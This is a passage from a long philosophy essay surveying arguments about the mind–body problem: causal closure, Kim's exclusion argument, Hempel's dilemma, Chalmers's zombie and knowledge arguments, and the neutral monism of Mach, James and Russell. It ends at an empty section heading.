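Suppose a pain makes someone cry out. By the second premise, some physical event, presumably in the nervous system, is sufficient to cause the cry. If the pain is something separate, the cry has two sufficient causes. This occasionally happens, as when two independently fired bullets hit a victim at the same moment and either would have killed, but the third premise rules out its happening every time anyone winces, speaks or scratches. The pain must therefore be the neural event, or part of it.

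A dualist who rejects the first premise has to accept epiphenomenalism, which implies that toothache never makes anyone wince. Rejecting the third means accepting that every action involves a coincidence like that of the two bullets. Most dualists find both options unattractive, so they argue against the second premise, causal closure.

Critics of the causal closure argument begin with the wording of its premise that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. E. J. Lowe imagined a case in which a brain event causes a non-physical pain, and the pain causes a grimace. The brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the grimace because it causes the grimace through the pain, so closure and dualism are both true in this case. Garcia (2014), in *Closing in on Causal Closure*, concludes that the argument needs the stronger premise that every physical effect has a direct cause that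 produces it entirely through its physical properties. Garcia seems to be right, which means the argument also needs stronger evidence.

Another difficulty is that many philosophers of physics, following Bertrand Russell, doubt that fundamental physics involves causes. Its equations describe how one state of the world follows from another without labelling anything as a cause. Materialists can instead state closure as the claim that earlier physical conditions and the laws of physics fix every physical event, or at least its probability. Probability is included because some quantum events may be random. David Papineau explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) that such randomness would not allow an immaterial mind to affect what happens, because the mind would have to change probabilities that physical conditions have already fixed.

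### The evidence from physiology

Papineau argues that closure, which critics sometimes call an article of faith, was a discovery, and that scientists accepted it only after changing their minds several times about what can move matter. After Newton's followers gave up the rule that bodies move one another only by contact, some believed in special mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. In the nineteenth century the conservation of energy narrowed the possibilities again, because a force that arose spontaneously might have created energy. Mental forces were still acceptable as long as they obeyed strict laws, and many people thought the mind stored "nervous energy" and released it in action. Then twentieth-century physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found only forces that also operate outside living bodies. By the middle of the century few scientists still believed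 in any others.

This would explain why arguments for materialism became common in the 1950s. Smart's paper fits this explanation fairly well, since he gave the progress of mechanistic explanation in biology as his reason for expecting sensations to be physical. He did not state closure as a premise, but Papineau thinks he relied on it, because nobody could dismiss sensations as danglers if they might be needed to explain how people behave.

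Papineau gives two inductive arguments for closure. The first is that forces which once seemed special have repeatedly turned out to be combinations of a few basic physical ones, so a mental force probably would too. Garcia objects that this begs the question, since mental forces might be basic. That seems too harsh, because any inductive argument extends a pattern to unchecked cases. The second argument is that special forces in the body ought to have shown up by now. Garcia replies that physicists know little about deep space but can apply well-established laws to it, whereas neuroscientists have no principles secure enough to apply to the parts of the brain they do not yet understand. But Papineau does not need a law of neuroscience, because neurons throughout the brain consist of much the same kinds of molecules, and he expects these molecules to behave the same way everywhere.

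Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, acknowledge that the significance of physiologists' failure to find mental forces depends on whether they would have noticed them. In the same way, failing to see bats in a cellar is a poor reason to think there are none if one only goes there by day. A force strong enough to make a single neuron fire without its usual electrical currents would probably have been detected in the laboratory. A slight influence spread across millions of neurons might not have been, and nobody has traced the physical causes of an ordinary decision from beginning to end.

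Gibb argues that even if energy is always conserved and there is no special mental energy, it does not follow that minds make no difference to matter, because they might make a difference without supplying energy. Gibb suggests that mental events are "double preventers", events that prevent something that would have prevented a movement. A passenger who stops another from pulling the emergency cord does not drive the train, but the train would not have arrived without the first passenger. Likewise, in Gibb's theory, a decision does not cause an arm to rise but allows neural events to cause it.

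Gibb's proposal does show that conservation of energy does not settle whether closure is true. But it has a familiar problem as an account of how minds work. If a neural event that would have blocked the movement did not occur, a physiologist can ask why, and may find an ordinary physical explanation. Gibb needs cases in which there is no such explanation. Closure has considerable evidence in its favour, and dualists have not yet found a neuron that violates it, but Papineau goes too far in saying that a century of research has "fully established" it by normal inductive standards.

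### Kim's exclusion argument

The causal argument is also a problem for some materialists. Those who accept Putnam's argument about the octopus usually call themselves non-reductive physicalists. They think that pain is a different property from any neural property, because an octopus can have one without the other. They also think that in each creature some neural state realizes the pain, so that being in that state is enough to be in pain.

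Jaegwon Kim argued that materialists cannot hold both that pains are distinct from the physical states that realize them and that pains have effects. Let N be the neural state that realizes the pain of a stubbed toe, and suppose that N is enough to cause a cry. If the pain is not N, then either the cry has two sufficient causes or the pain has no effect on it. The first option conflicts with the principle that effects do not regularly have two sufficient causes, and the second is epiphenomenalism. Kim concluded that a materialist who thinks pains have effects must identify them with physical states. In that case human pain and octopus pain may well be different things that share a name, as Lewis thought.

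The usual reply is that the ban covers only independent causes. Two bullets are independent because either could have hit without the other. N and the pain are not independent, because nothing could be in N without being in pain. Karen Bennett suggested testing for real double causation by asking whether the effect would still have occurred if either cause had happened without the other. For the bullets, the answer is yes both times. But to a materialist it makes no sense to ask what would have happened if N had occurred without the pain, because materialists think that is impossible.

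The reply seems right, but it depends on the claim that N could not occur without pain, and people who think zombies are possible deny that claim. A dualist who thinks pain necessarily accompanies N could also give this reply, so a materialist has to add that N grounds the pain and that the pain therefore does not count as an extra cause.

Others have tried to show that the pain is the cause and N is not. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon that pecks at a crimson tile. If the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red, it seems more accurate to say that the tile's being red caused the peck than that its being crimson did. Similarly, if someone would have cried out whichever pattern of neurons had realized the pain, the pain seems a better candidate for the cause than the exact pattern. But then the cry no longer has the specific neural cause that closure seemed to guarantee. The broader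 cause may also be reducible, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* point out, a broad mental state might still be identical with a broad brain state.

### What "physical" means

These arguments are worth little if nobody can say what "physical" means. The obvious definition is whatever physicists describe, but as Carl Hempel pointed out in 1980, that depends on which physicists we mean. Eighteenth-century physicists believed in caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat, and today's physicists know that their theories are incomplete. This leads to a problem known as Hempel's dilemma. If "physical" means what is in current physics, materialism is almost certainly false, because the next new particle or field would refute it. If it means what will be in a finished physics, nobody knows what materialism means, and a finished physics might even include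 experiences among its basic ingredients.

Smart and Lewis defended the use of current physics because they thought future discoveries would not affect the parts that explain how brains work. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *Hempel's Dilemma: Not Only for Physicalism*, reply that physicists have a poor record of predicting how much is left to discover. In 1903, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics, Albert Michelson wrote that the important fundamental laws were all known. His mistake is relevant here because chemists now use quantum mechanics to explain the bonds that hold the brain's molecules together. Still, a revolution in physics could change the explanation of those bonds without changing what neurons do. Materialists would have to worry about a discovery that something mental was among the basic ingredients of the world, and Michelson's mistake gives no particular reason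 to expect one.

Other materialists treat materialism as a policy of believing in whatever the best physics of the day contains, rather than as a claim. A policy cannot be true or false, so this version of materialism no longer answers the question of what exists.

Daniel Stoljar argues in *Hempel's Dilemma* that current and finished physics are not the only two choices for defining "physical". Medieval philosophers explained the flight of a thrown stone by its impetus, a power the thrower gave it that slowly ran out. Nothing has impetus, so neither current nor finished physics would include it. Yet impetus would have been a physical property if it had existed. People must therefore be able to recognize a physical property without consulting either theory. This is a good objection to the dilemma as Hempel's followers state it, but materialists still have to explain what makes impetus physical.

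Montero and Papineau think materialists can use "physical" to mean "not fundamentally mental", a definition they call the *via negativa*, or negative way. A pain can be physical in this sense as long as it consists of things that are not mental. The causal argument still works with this definition. If every non-mental effect has a cause that is not fundamentally mental, then a pain that makes someone cry out is not fundamentally mental either. Carl Gillett and Gene Witmer objected that the dilemma also applies to the materialists' evidence, because it comes from physiology, and a future physiology might include irreducibly mental causes. Montero and Papineau reply that they rely only on the fact that physiologists have looked for such causes and so far found none. The reply seems sufficient, since a prediction from present evidence can be reasonable without being certain.

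The definition suits an argument with dualists or idealists, but it is otherwise too broad. A life force that had nothing to do with minds would count as physical. So would the basic elements of neutral monism, because they are not mental, and neutral monism would then be a kind of materialism. To keep the two views apart, a materialist has to add a positive condition, for instance that the basic things are broadly like the ones physicists have described so far. This condition is vague, but it excludes life forces and does not depend on every detail of current physics.

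Firt and colleagues argue that the dilemma applies to any theory that explains what we observe by something deeper and that might change as people learn more. They do not try to solve it. A dualist needs an account of matter, of mind and of how the two go together, and all three may change. The dualist's use of the word "physical" is also no clearer than the materialist's. Firt and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that nobody can offer pain as a clear example of the mental without assuming that materialism is false. A materialist and a dualist can both point to the pain in a stubbed toe and agree that it is an experience, whatever it turns out to be made of. Dualists and idealists, unlike materialists, can therefore start from something familiar when they say what they take to be fundamental.

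## Chalmers's naturalistic dualism

David Chalmers holds that someone could be in the neural state that realizes pain without being in pain. Materialists who answer Kim's exclusion argument usually rely on the claim that this is impossible. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argues that the physical facts do not guarantee that anyone feels anything, and that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, as mass and electric charge are. On his view, psychophysical laws connect experience to what happens in brains. He calls this position naturalistic dualism, and he came to it reluctantly, after hoping for years to find a materialist theory.

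Neuroscientists can hope to explain how a brain registers a stubbed toe, directs attention to it and produces a cry. Chalmers calls these "easy" problems, because solving them only requires finding the mechanisms responsible. The "hard" problem is explaining why the processing comes with a feeling. He argues that no physical theory could solve it. Physicists describe how things are arranged and how they change, and one can derive only more facts about arrangement and change from such a description. Such facts are enough to explain digestion or memory, but the painfulness of pain does not seem to be one of them.

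Chalmers wants to treat experience the way nineteenth-century physicists treated electromagnetism. When they could not explain it with the laws of mechanics, James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and looked for new laws. Chalmers's theory would not explain why there is any experience at all, but physicists do not explain why there is any matter either. The comparison is weak in one respect, because physicists accepted charge to help explain how bodies move, whereas Chalmers accepts causal closure and so does not need experience to explain any movement. For the same reason he does not posit a soul that acts on neurons, and in *The Conscious Mind* he is a property dualist.

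### Three proposed laws

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers proposes three principles that connect physical processes with experience. According to the principle of structural coherence, whatever someone experiences corresponds to information that their brain can use to guide speech and behaviour, and the experience has the same structure as the information. For example, colour experiences vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. A scientist who understood a bat's brain well enough could therefore work out the structure of the bat's experience, but not everything about the experience, because different experiences can share a structure. If someone's experiences of red and green had always been swapped, for instance, the structure would be the same.

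Under Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, two systems have the same kind of experience if they have the same functional organization, described in enough detail to determine how each would behave. This resembles Putnam's functionalism, but Putnam thought that pain is a functional state, while Chalmers thinks that a functional state produces pain by a law of nature.

Neither principle is simple enough to be a basic law, since both apply to complicated things such as brains. Chalmers proposes as a basic law that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. He defines information, roughly, as a range of possible states whose differences affect something else. A thermostat has very few such states, so it might have a very simple experience. Chalmers calls this proposal "more of an idea than a theory".

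### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends organizational invariance with a thought experiment. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experiences. Suppose the principle is false, and a robot with silicon chips instead of neurons could have exactly Chalmers's functional organization but feel nothing. A surgeon could then turn Chalmers into the robot step by step:

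1. The surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every incoming signal just as the neuron did. The rest of the brain carries on as before.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips now exchange digital signals directly.
3. The surgeon continues until only chips remain.

If the patient is at a basketball game throughout, he admires the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache at every stage, because his functional organization never changes. He experiences the colors, the noise and the pain at the start, but if the robot feels nothing, he experiences none of them by the end.

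The experience of the patient, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might vanish all at once. But then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would wipe out a whole field of experience, and no known basic law involves such a jump. Or his experience might fade. Halfway through the replacement, Joe would see a washed-out pink, hear a distant rumble and feel a slight twinge in his head, while sincerely insisting that the red is vivid and the headache terrible. He would be rational and attentive, and his brain would do everything it did before, yet he would be wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it and concludes that the robot would be conscious.

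John Searle instead imagined that such a patient, as he goes blind, tries to cry out but hears his own voice calmly announce that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that something in the brain would have to correspond to this horrified thought, but the remaining neurons are doing only what they did when the patient was enjoying the game. Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, but unlike Joe, these patients also reason badly.

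Chalmers uses another version to argue that the robot would have the same kind of experiences as he does. Suppose it saw blue where he sees red. If the surgeon replaced the brain in ten stages, at least one stage would have to change the colour noticeably. The surgeon could install the chips for that stage beside the neurons, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour the patient sees when he looks at an apple, but he would not notice any change.

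Both versions depend on the premise that a rational, attentive person cannot be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers supports it with familiar cases, but everyone in those cases has neurons, so someone who thinks that neurons matter can say that the premise holds only for beings with neurons. He also cannot say that experiences keep people's judgments accurate by causing them, because he thinks the judgments have complete physical causes. The thought experiment makes organizational invariance a natural guess, and Chalmers does not claim to have proved it. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that even if the principle is true, the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have the right organization.

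Chalmers thinks someone like Joe could exist in a world with different psychophysical laws, though not in ours. This possibility makes consciousness strongly emergent, unlike the liquidity of water, which is just a matter of how the molecules behave. Given our psychophysical laws, though, an exact physical copy of a person would have exactly the same experiences.

### Mary and the zombies

Chalmers still needs a reason to think that the physical facts would not be enough by themselves. He uses two related arguments, one of which Frank Jackson published in 1982. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision there. One day she sees something red. Jackson's knowledge argument runs:

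1. Before she sees red, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like to see it.
3. So there is a fact about seeing red that she did not know before.
4. So some facts about seeing red are not physical.

The zombie argument does not depend on what anyone knows. A zombie, being a physical duplicate of a person, winces and says that its toe hurts, but it feels nothing. In outline:

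1. People in our world have experiences.
2. A world physically identical to ours, but in which everyone is a zombie, is conceivable.
3. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible.
4. So the physical facts do not guarantee that anyone has experiences.
5. Materialism implies that they do, so materialism is false.

Chalmers argues from the conceivability of a zombie, a body without a mind, and considers this an improvement on Descartes's argument from the conceivability of a mind without a body. Materialists can accept that immaterial minds exist in some other possible world, as long as the minds in ours are physical, but they cannot accept that zombies are possible. Chalmers borrows an image from Kripke to explain that if zombies are possible, God still had to add minds after creating everything physical.

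### Why pain is not like water

An obvious objection to the zombie argument is that people can conceive of impossible things. Before people knew chemistry, they could conceive of water that was not H₂O, even though such water is impossible because water is H₂O.

Chalmers answers with a theory called two-dimensional semantics. An intension is a rule that gives, for each possible world, whatever a word picks out there. Chalmers thinks that a word such as "water" has two. Its primary intension gives what the word picks out in a world if that world turns out to be the actual one. This is roughly the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes. Its secondary intension gives what the word picks out in a world that we treat as a mere alternative to the actual one. Since the liquid in our rivers is H₂O, the secondary intension of "water" picks out H₂O in every world. The two come apart in a world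 whose rivers contain another chemical, XYZ:

| Intension of "water" | In our world | In a world with XYZ in its rivers and no H₂O |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | H₂O | XYZ |
| Secondary | H₂O | Nothing |

Someone who thinks they are conceiving of water without H₂O is conceiving of the XYZ world. That world is possible, and their only mistake is to call the liquid in it water. The example therefore shows that people can misdescribe the world they conceive of, not that a conceivable world can be impossible.

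As Kripke argued, anything that feels like a pain is a pain, so a materialist cannot object that people misdescribe the zombie world in the same way, mistaking the absence of something that resembles pain for the absence of pain. The word "pain" refers to whatever feels that way, whether a world is considered as actual or as a mere alternative, so its two intensions coincide. Chalmers adds that even if "pain" is used as a name for a brain state, the zombie world still lacks the feeling, which is enough for his argument.

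Another way to avoid the dualist conclusion is to suppose that electrons, which physicists describe by what they do, also have a hidden inner nature that produces experience. A world without that nature would only seem physically identical to ours. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously but regards it as closer to neutral monism than to materialism.

### How materialists reply

Some materialists deny that zombies are conceivable. Daniel Dennett argued that people who think they can imagine a zombie have not imagined it in enough detail. A zombie would wince at an injury, and it would also remember the injury, dread the next one, compare it with toothache and wonder whether it is conscious. Dennett thought that anyone who imagined all this would find nothing that the zombie lacked. A nineteenth-century vitalist might likewise have thought it possible to imagine a cat that was physically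 normal but not alive.

Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether a mechanism could grow, heal and reproduce, and their doubts ended when biologists found out how. He already grants that a mechanism can do everything a person does, and he still wants to know why doing it feels like something. The two cases seem different, but the difference will not persuade someone who thinks there is no more to a feeling than what it does. Chalmers admits that argument cannot settle the matter at this point. In his experience, almost a third of people take the opposing view.

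David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that when Mary sees red, she gains the ability to recognize it by sight and to imagine it, but does not learn a fact. Similarly, people can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it, but that doesn't show that cycling is non-physical. Chalmers thinks this reply is coherent but very hard to believe, because Mary seems to learn something that can be true or false. Brian Loar pointed out that she can use what she learns as the "if" part of a sentence, which she could not do with an ability: if seeing red is like this and seeing blue is like this, then seeing purple is probably like that. William Lycan added that if Mary then tries to imagine a colour she has not seen, she may get it right or wrong. These objections seem strong, even if Mary gains some abilities as well.

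Loar thought that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. Someone can know that Superman flies without knowing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same man. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state that is the experience of red, and now she can think about it in a new way. Chalmers objects that in ordinary cases of this kind the person is always missing a further fact. Someone who does not know that Clark Kent flies, for example, also does not know that a certain reporter wears a cape. So if Mary's new concept picks out a brain state by how it feels, then how it feels is a further fact that she did not know.

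Loar replied that phenomenal concepts, the ones people acquire by having an experience, refer to a brain state directly, not by way of some feature of it. A person normally has to be in the state to acquire the concept, which explains why Mary lacked it. It also explains why a thought about pain and a thought about neurons seem to be about different things, even if they are about the same thing. This may be the materialists' best reply, because it offers a physical explanation of why zombies seem possible when they are not.

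Chalmers later tried to answer this appeal to phenomenal concepts with a dilemma about whether zombies would have the special feature of those concepts. If they would not, the feature is as hard to explain physically as consciousness is. If they would, the feature does not explain how people know what their experiences are like, since zombies have no such knowledge. Materialists can accept that a physical duplicate would have these special concepts and still deny that it would lack experience. They need the concepts only to explain why brains and feelings seem so different.

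Loar's reply implies that the zombie world is impossible although nothing in its description rules it out. Chalmers calls this a "strong" necessity and argues that there are no other examples. Water is not one, because a world with XYZ in place of H2O is possible. Mathematics does not supply one either, because a mathematician who cannot tell whether a conjecture is true has not clearly conceived of a world in which it is false. Chalmers also objects that a strong necessity would have no explanation. Papineau replies that identities do not need one. It makes sense to ask why people believe that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but not why he was.

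Materialists can also use the inference from conceivability to possibility against Chalmers. Keith Frankish asks us to conceive of an "anti-zombie", an exact physical duplicate of a person who has no non-physical properties but is still conscious. If anti-zombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then the physical facts can be enough for consciousness, so zombies are impossible and the two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers can reply that nobody really conceives of physical facts being enough for an experience, and that people merely fail to notice a contradiction, but Dennett said the same about zombies. The zombie argument is a good reason to think that nobody can deduce experience from physics as we know it, but a much weaker reason to think that experience is not physical.

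### Experience without effects

Because Chalmers accepts causal closure and thinks that pain is not physical, he seems committed to epiphenomenalism. He leaves open whether his theory implies it, because he thinks nobody understands causation well enough to say. A lawful connection between pains and cries might be enough for pains to cause cries, although the hair colours of identical twins are also lawfully connected and neither causes the other. Or perhaps the cry has two sufficient causes, the pain and a physical event. Chalmers prefers Bertrand Russell's suggestion that experience, or something close to it, is what physical things are like in themselves.

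Chalmers accepts that on any of these views one could fully explain the cry without mentioning the pain. He argues that this seems so wrong because people notice that cries follow pains but do not notice the brain state that leads to both, so they would take the pain for the cause even if it were not.

A dualist could instead give up causal closure. The neuroscientist John Eccles suggested that the mind chooses among outcomes that quantum mechanics leaves to chance. Chalmers points out that one could in principle test this by simulating a brain with truly random outcomes. If Eccles were right, the simulation should behave less sensibly than a real brain, which Chalmers thinks very unlikely. He also argues that interaction would not help, because one could describe everything the mind did to the neurons without mentioning that it felt anything. That conclusion does not seem to follow. One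 can imagine something else playing the role of charge, but charge still makes electrons repel each other. Similarly, if pains moved neurons, they would be among the causes of cries.

William James used evolution to argue against epiphenomenalism in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Burns hurt, and eating when hungry is pleasant. Natural selection can explain this if feelings affect behaviour, since animals that enjoyed being burned would have left few descendants. If feelings have no effect on behaviour, natural selection cannot favour one feeling over another, and it is a mystery why burns hurt rather than feel pleasant.

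Jackson answered the simpler question of why evolution would produce something useless with the example of a polar bear's coat. The coat's weight does not help the bear, but a warm coat has to be heavy. Chalmers similarly thinks that the psychophysical laws have always held, so experience appeared automatically once suitable brains had evolved. Neither reply explains why harmful things hurt. Chalmers could say that the laws link pain to the kind of organization that makes animals avoid things, and that natural selection ensures that animals avoid fire. But the laws could have linked the same organization to pleasure, so the match is still a matter of luck. A functionalist who thinks that pain is whatever makes animals avoid harm does not have this problem. James's objection shows a real disadvantage of Chalmers's view but does not refute it, because every theory has to accept some laws without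 explanation.

Epiphenomenalists also find it harder to explain how anyone knows that other people have minds. They cannot say that another person's pain best explains a cry, because they hold that pain does not cause behaviour. Jackson replied with an analogy: someone who reads in one newspaper that Tottenham Hotspur won can infer that another newspaper reports the same result, because the match caused both reports. Similarly, one can infer a brain state from a cry, and a pain from the brain state. The second inference requires a psychophysical law, which each person can check only in their own case. That is a small sample, but a law that applies to everyone is simpler than one that applies to only one person. The reply is reasonable, although it is odd for belief in a friend's headache to depend on a theory about the laws of nature.

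### Why people say they are conscious

Epiphenomenalism is hardest to accept when applied to what people say about consciousness. Chalmers imagines his zombie twin, who also writes about consciousness and says he loves deep greens and purples. Everything the twin writes has a physical explanation, because his world is purely physical. The same physical processes occur in Chalmers, so they explain what he writes too, without reference to his consciousness. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment and considers it the greatest difficulty for his kind of theory.

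The twin wrongly believes that he is conscious. Chalmers arrived at the same belief by the same physical process, so it is not obvious how he can know that he is right. He answers that an experience can justify a belief without causing it. Someone in pain is directly acquainted with the pain, and the pain itself is their evidence, which the twin lacks. Chalmers thinks there are independent reasons to accept this. If people knew about their pains only through the effects of those pains, as they know about tables, they could doubt whether they felt anything at all, and he thinks they cannot.

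Acquaintance may explain why the belief is justified if it is true, but it leaves a coincidence unexplained. Physical causes alone were enough to make Chalmers believe in his experiences, and separate laws produced experiences that matched the belief. Jackson came to reject this kind of view, and by the late 1990s he had given up the knowledge argument. If the felt quality of seeing red has no effects, it does not cause Mary to say that she has learned something, so her statement is poor evidence for a non-physical fact. Jackson now holds that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way. When Mary sees a tomato, she represents it as red in a way she never has before, but she does not discover an extra property of her experience.

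Illusionists, including Dennett and Frankish, hold that phenomenal consciousness as Chalmers describes it does not exist, and that we need to explain only why people believe in it. Chalmers himself sketches how such an explanation might go. An intelligent machine would probably have access to the results of its perception but not to the processes that produced them. If asked how it knew that a tricycle was red, it would say that the tricycle just looked red, and it might wonder why red looked that way. If people are similar, they would believe in an inexplicable inner redness whether or not it existed. Atheists argue similarly that if psychology explains why people believe in gods, the belief is not evidence that gods exist.

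Chalmers regards this as the most powerful argument for a reductive or eliminativist view. He rejects it because people believe in gods partly to explain other things, such as the order in nature, whereas pain is itself one of the things that need explaining. Illusionists can agree that someone who stubs a toe is in a state they dislike and want to end. They deny only that the state has a felt quality beyond what it does. That is very hard to believe while in pain, and it seems reasonable to trust the pain more than any theory. But Chalmers cannot say that the pain makes him so sure, because his zombie twin is just as sure.

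## Neutral monism: Mach, James and Russell

Neutral monism holds that minds and physical objects consist of the same neutral elements. In this theory, a mind is one way of grouping the elements and a physical object is another, much as a librarian can group the same books by author or by subject. Bertrand Russell adopted the theory from the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach and the American psychologist William James. His idea that experience may be the inner nature of physical things, which Chalmers prefers to epiphenomenalism, grew out of it.

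### Mach's elements

In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), Mach started from colours, sounds, pressures and temperatures, which he called elements. He worked on both physics and the senses, and he wanted a point of view he could keep when he moved between them.

Mach gives the example of a white ball that turns yellow in front of a sodium lamp, or when the observer takes santonin, a drug that affects colour vision. Studying how the yellow depends on the lamp is physics, and studying how it depends on the eye is psychology, but the yellow is the same in both cases. Mach concluded that a colour is a physical object in one set of connections and a sensation in another.

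For Mach, ordinary objects are groups of elements that hold together for a while. His table might get an ink stain, or lose a leg and be repaired, and still be the table at which he wrote every day. People can take away any one feature of a table and still recognize it, so they imagine that they could take away all its features and have something left over, an unknowable "thing-in-itself". That is like arguing that an orchestra needs no players because it can do without any one of them. Mach treated the self in the same way. Having a sensation of green means that green occurs in a group with certain memories, moods and other sensations. When a person dies, all that is lost is this grouping of elements.

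### James's room

In *Does 'Consciousness' Exist?*, James (1904) argued that thoughts exist but are not made of any special stuff. He called the basic material of the world "pure experience". A piece of it becomes a thought or a thing only when it enters into relations with other pieces.

Suppose someone is reading in a room. Philosophers had long puzzled over how the room could be both out in space and in the reader's mind. James answered that one point can be on two lines if they cross there, and that the experience of the room is likewise where two histories cross. One is the history of the house, in which carpenters built the room, decorators papered it, and somebody may one day pull it down. The other is the reader's biography, including the feelings and decisions that led them to sit there and the thoughts that will follow.

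Different things are true of the room in each history. As part of the house, it has been there for thirty years, someone has to pay rent for it, and destroying it would take an earthquake or a gang of men. As part of the biography, it may have begun a minute ago, it costs nothing, and the reader can get rid of it by closing their eyes.

James held that an imagined fire has heat, as a real one does, but that its heat has no effects: "Mental fire is what won't burn real sticks." This was his reply to the objection that a fire and the thought of a fire can hardly consist of the same thing, because only the fire is hot. In his view, people classify experiences that reliably act on one another as physical and the rest as mental. He considered pain a halfway case because people call both objects and experiences "painful", and pain has effects in both groups. He expected many readers to protest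 that they could feel their own consciousness, but when he looked for his own, he found mostly his breathing.

James's example has only one reader. If a second person sits down opposite, they see the room from the other side, and it is unclear which of the two experiences is the room. It is also unclear what the room is after both people leave. Russell's version of the theory deals with both problems.

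### Russell's stars and places

Russell criticized neutral monism for several years before he accepted it in 1918. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he explained how to build both minds and physical objects out of what he called "appearances". His main example is a photographic plate exposed on a clear night, which records many stars, each with its own effect on the plate. Russell inferred that something connected with each star is happening at the plate and at every place between the plate and the star. These happenings are appearances in his sense, even if nobody is there to see the star.

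With three stars and three places, the appearances form a grid:

| | At a photographic plate | At a point in empty space | In an observer's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sirius** | The effect of Sirius on the plate | The effect of Sirius there, which nobody sees | The observer's sight of Sirius |
| **Vega** | The effect of Vega on the plate | The effect of Vega there, which nobody sees | The observer's sight of Vega |
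| **Betelgeuse** | The effect of Betelgeuse on the plate | The effect of Betelgeuse there, which nobody sees | The observer's sight of Betelgeuse |

Each row is a physical object. Sirius is the set of all its appearances at different places, and there is no further star behind them. Each column is what Russell called a perspective, the way everything appears from one place. The plate has a perspective but no mind. The column for the brain consists of the observer's perceptions at that moment and is part of a mind that also includes the same person's memories and later perceptions. The observer's sight of Sirius belongs to both a row and a column, just as James's room belongs to both a house and a biography. If two people look at Sirius, their experiences are different members of the same row, and the rest of the row is still there when they look away.

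Anything between an object and the place where it appears, such as fog, blue spectacles, a telescope or an eye, can change the appearance. This effect shrinks as the place gets closer to the object, so Russell defined a piece of matter more exactly as the set of appearances that one approaches by moving ever closer to it. A perception is an appearance at a place where the things in between include sense organs and nerves.

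Russell could now distinguish psychology from physics without saying that they study different materials. When an actor crosses a stage, every spectator's view changes, and the views change together according to the laws of perspective. Physicists can therefore treat the whole set of views as one moving thing. But if the actor's face reminds one spectator of an old friend, the memory depends on that spectator's view, not on the whole set. Physical laws, such as the law of gravitation, are mostly about whole sets of views, while psychological laws are about single views, such as the law that one sensation calls up the image of another that used to accompany it.

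### What makes an element neutral

Images pose a problem for Russell's theory. He thought that memories and daydreams consist of images, which have the same nature as sensations but different causes, and in 1921 he tentatively held that images obey only psychological laws, such as the law of association. Images then meet one of his tests for neutrality, that an element be in itself neither mental nor physical, but not another, that both physical and psychological laws apply to it. Russell himself wrote that anything subject only to psychological laws could be called "purely mental", and some critics have concluded that his 1921 theory was really a form of dualism.

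The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005) discusses several other tests for neutrality. Under one, an element is neutral if it forms part of both minds and bodies, or could do so. But a materialist's particles can form part of both, so the philosopher Gregory Landini reads Russell as both a physicalist and a neutral monist. Under another, an element is neutral if it is both mental and physical in itself, which makes neutral monism hard to tell apart from panpsychism, or from Spinoza's view that there is a single substance with both natures.

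The best test of neutrality is whether elements are neither mental nor physical in themselves, because it makes neutral monism a separate theory. But this test only rules things out, so someone can know that an element is neither mental nor physical and still have no idea what it is.

### Whether the elements are mental after all

Mach, James and Russell identified some of their elements as colours, sounds and other things that people experience. Mach accepted that "the world consists only of our sensations". The Russian revolutionary V. I. Lenin, who attacked Mach in a book written in 1908, argued that Mach is an idealist if the elements are sensations, and that the word "element" means nothing if they are not. Other philosophers, including Karl Popper and Chalmers, have also suspected that the elements are mental.

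Neutral monists deny that seeing a red patch involves an act of awareness separate from the patch. The traditional account includes both, along with a person who sees. Russell once believed he could tell a noise apart from his hearing of it, but he later decided he had only ever found the noise. Without the act of awareness, only the noise or the red patch remains, and neither seems mental in itself. Each becomes a sensation through its relations to other elements. Russell compared being conscious of something to being an uncle, which a man becomes because of something that happens elsewhere.

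It is plausible that a colour could exist without anyone being aware of it, since most people think of colours as being on the surfaces of things. This is much harder to believe about pain, because a pain that nobody feels seems impossible. Mach observed that every kind of sensation can pass gradually into pain, as warmth does when someone moves a hand towards a fire, so he might have said that pain cannot be a special case. But the same observation can be used against him, because if pain cannot exist unfelt and warmth differs from it only in degree, perhaps the warmth that people feel cannot exist unfelt either.

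Chalmers objects more generally that no arrangement of qualities guarantees that anyone is aware of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional neutral monists would answer that being aware of a red patch is just having the patch in the right causal relations to the other elements that make up oneself. That would make them functionalists about awareness, though not about redness. They have an advantage over most materialists because they do not have to explain how colourless neurons produce redness. But it still seems conceivable that all the right relations hold without anyone being aware of anything, so neutral monists need an answer to the zombie argument as much as materialists do.

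### The realist reading of Mach

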